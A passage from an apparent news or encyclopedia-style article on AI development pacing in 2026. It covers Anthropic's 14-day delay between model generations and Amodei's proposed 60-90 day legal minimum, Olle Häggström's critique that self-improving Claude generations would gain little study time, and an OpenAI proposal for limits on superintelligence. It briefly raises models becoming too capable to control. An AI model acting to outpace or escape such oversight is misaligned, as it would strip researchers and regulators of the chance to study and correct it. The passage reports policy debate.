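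The period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors' demands for new models; Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei called the company's measures experiments and may lengthen the period.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer of a 14-day delay for each model generation was hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considered a case in which self-improvement takes off and six more generations of Claude follow. The offer would add only 12 weeks in total. Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add about 12 to 18 months, which would give researchers a more realistic chance to study each model before it helped to build the next. The actual delay could be smaller in both cases, because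 a company may spend some of the waiting period on tests it would have done anyway.

Häggström wants companies to stop, while Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. His company also profits from continuing, although it has accepted costly delays.

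OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. The Future of Life Institute's statement would forbid any superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed, whereas this kind of limit would allow some superintelligences and forbid others. To enforce it, a regulator would need a scale of intelligence that extended beyond the human range and a way to measure a model on it before the model became too capable to control.
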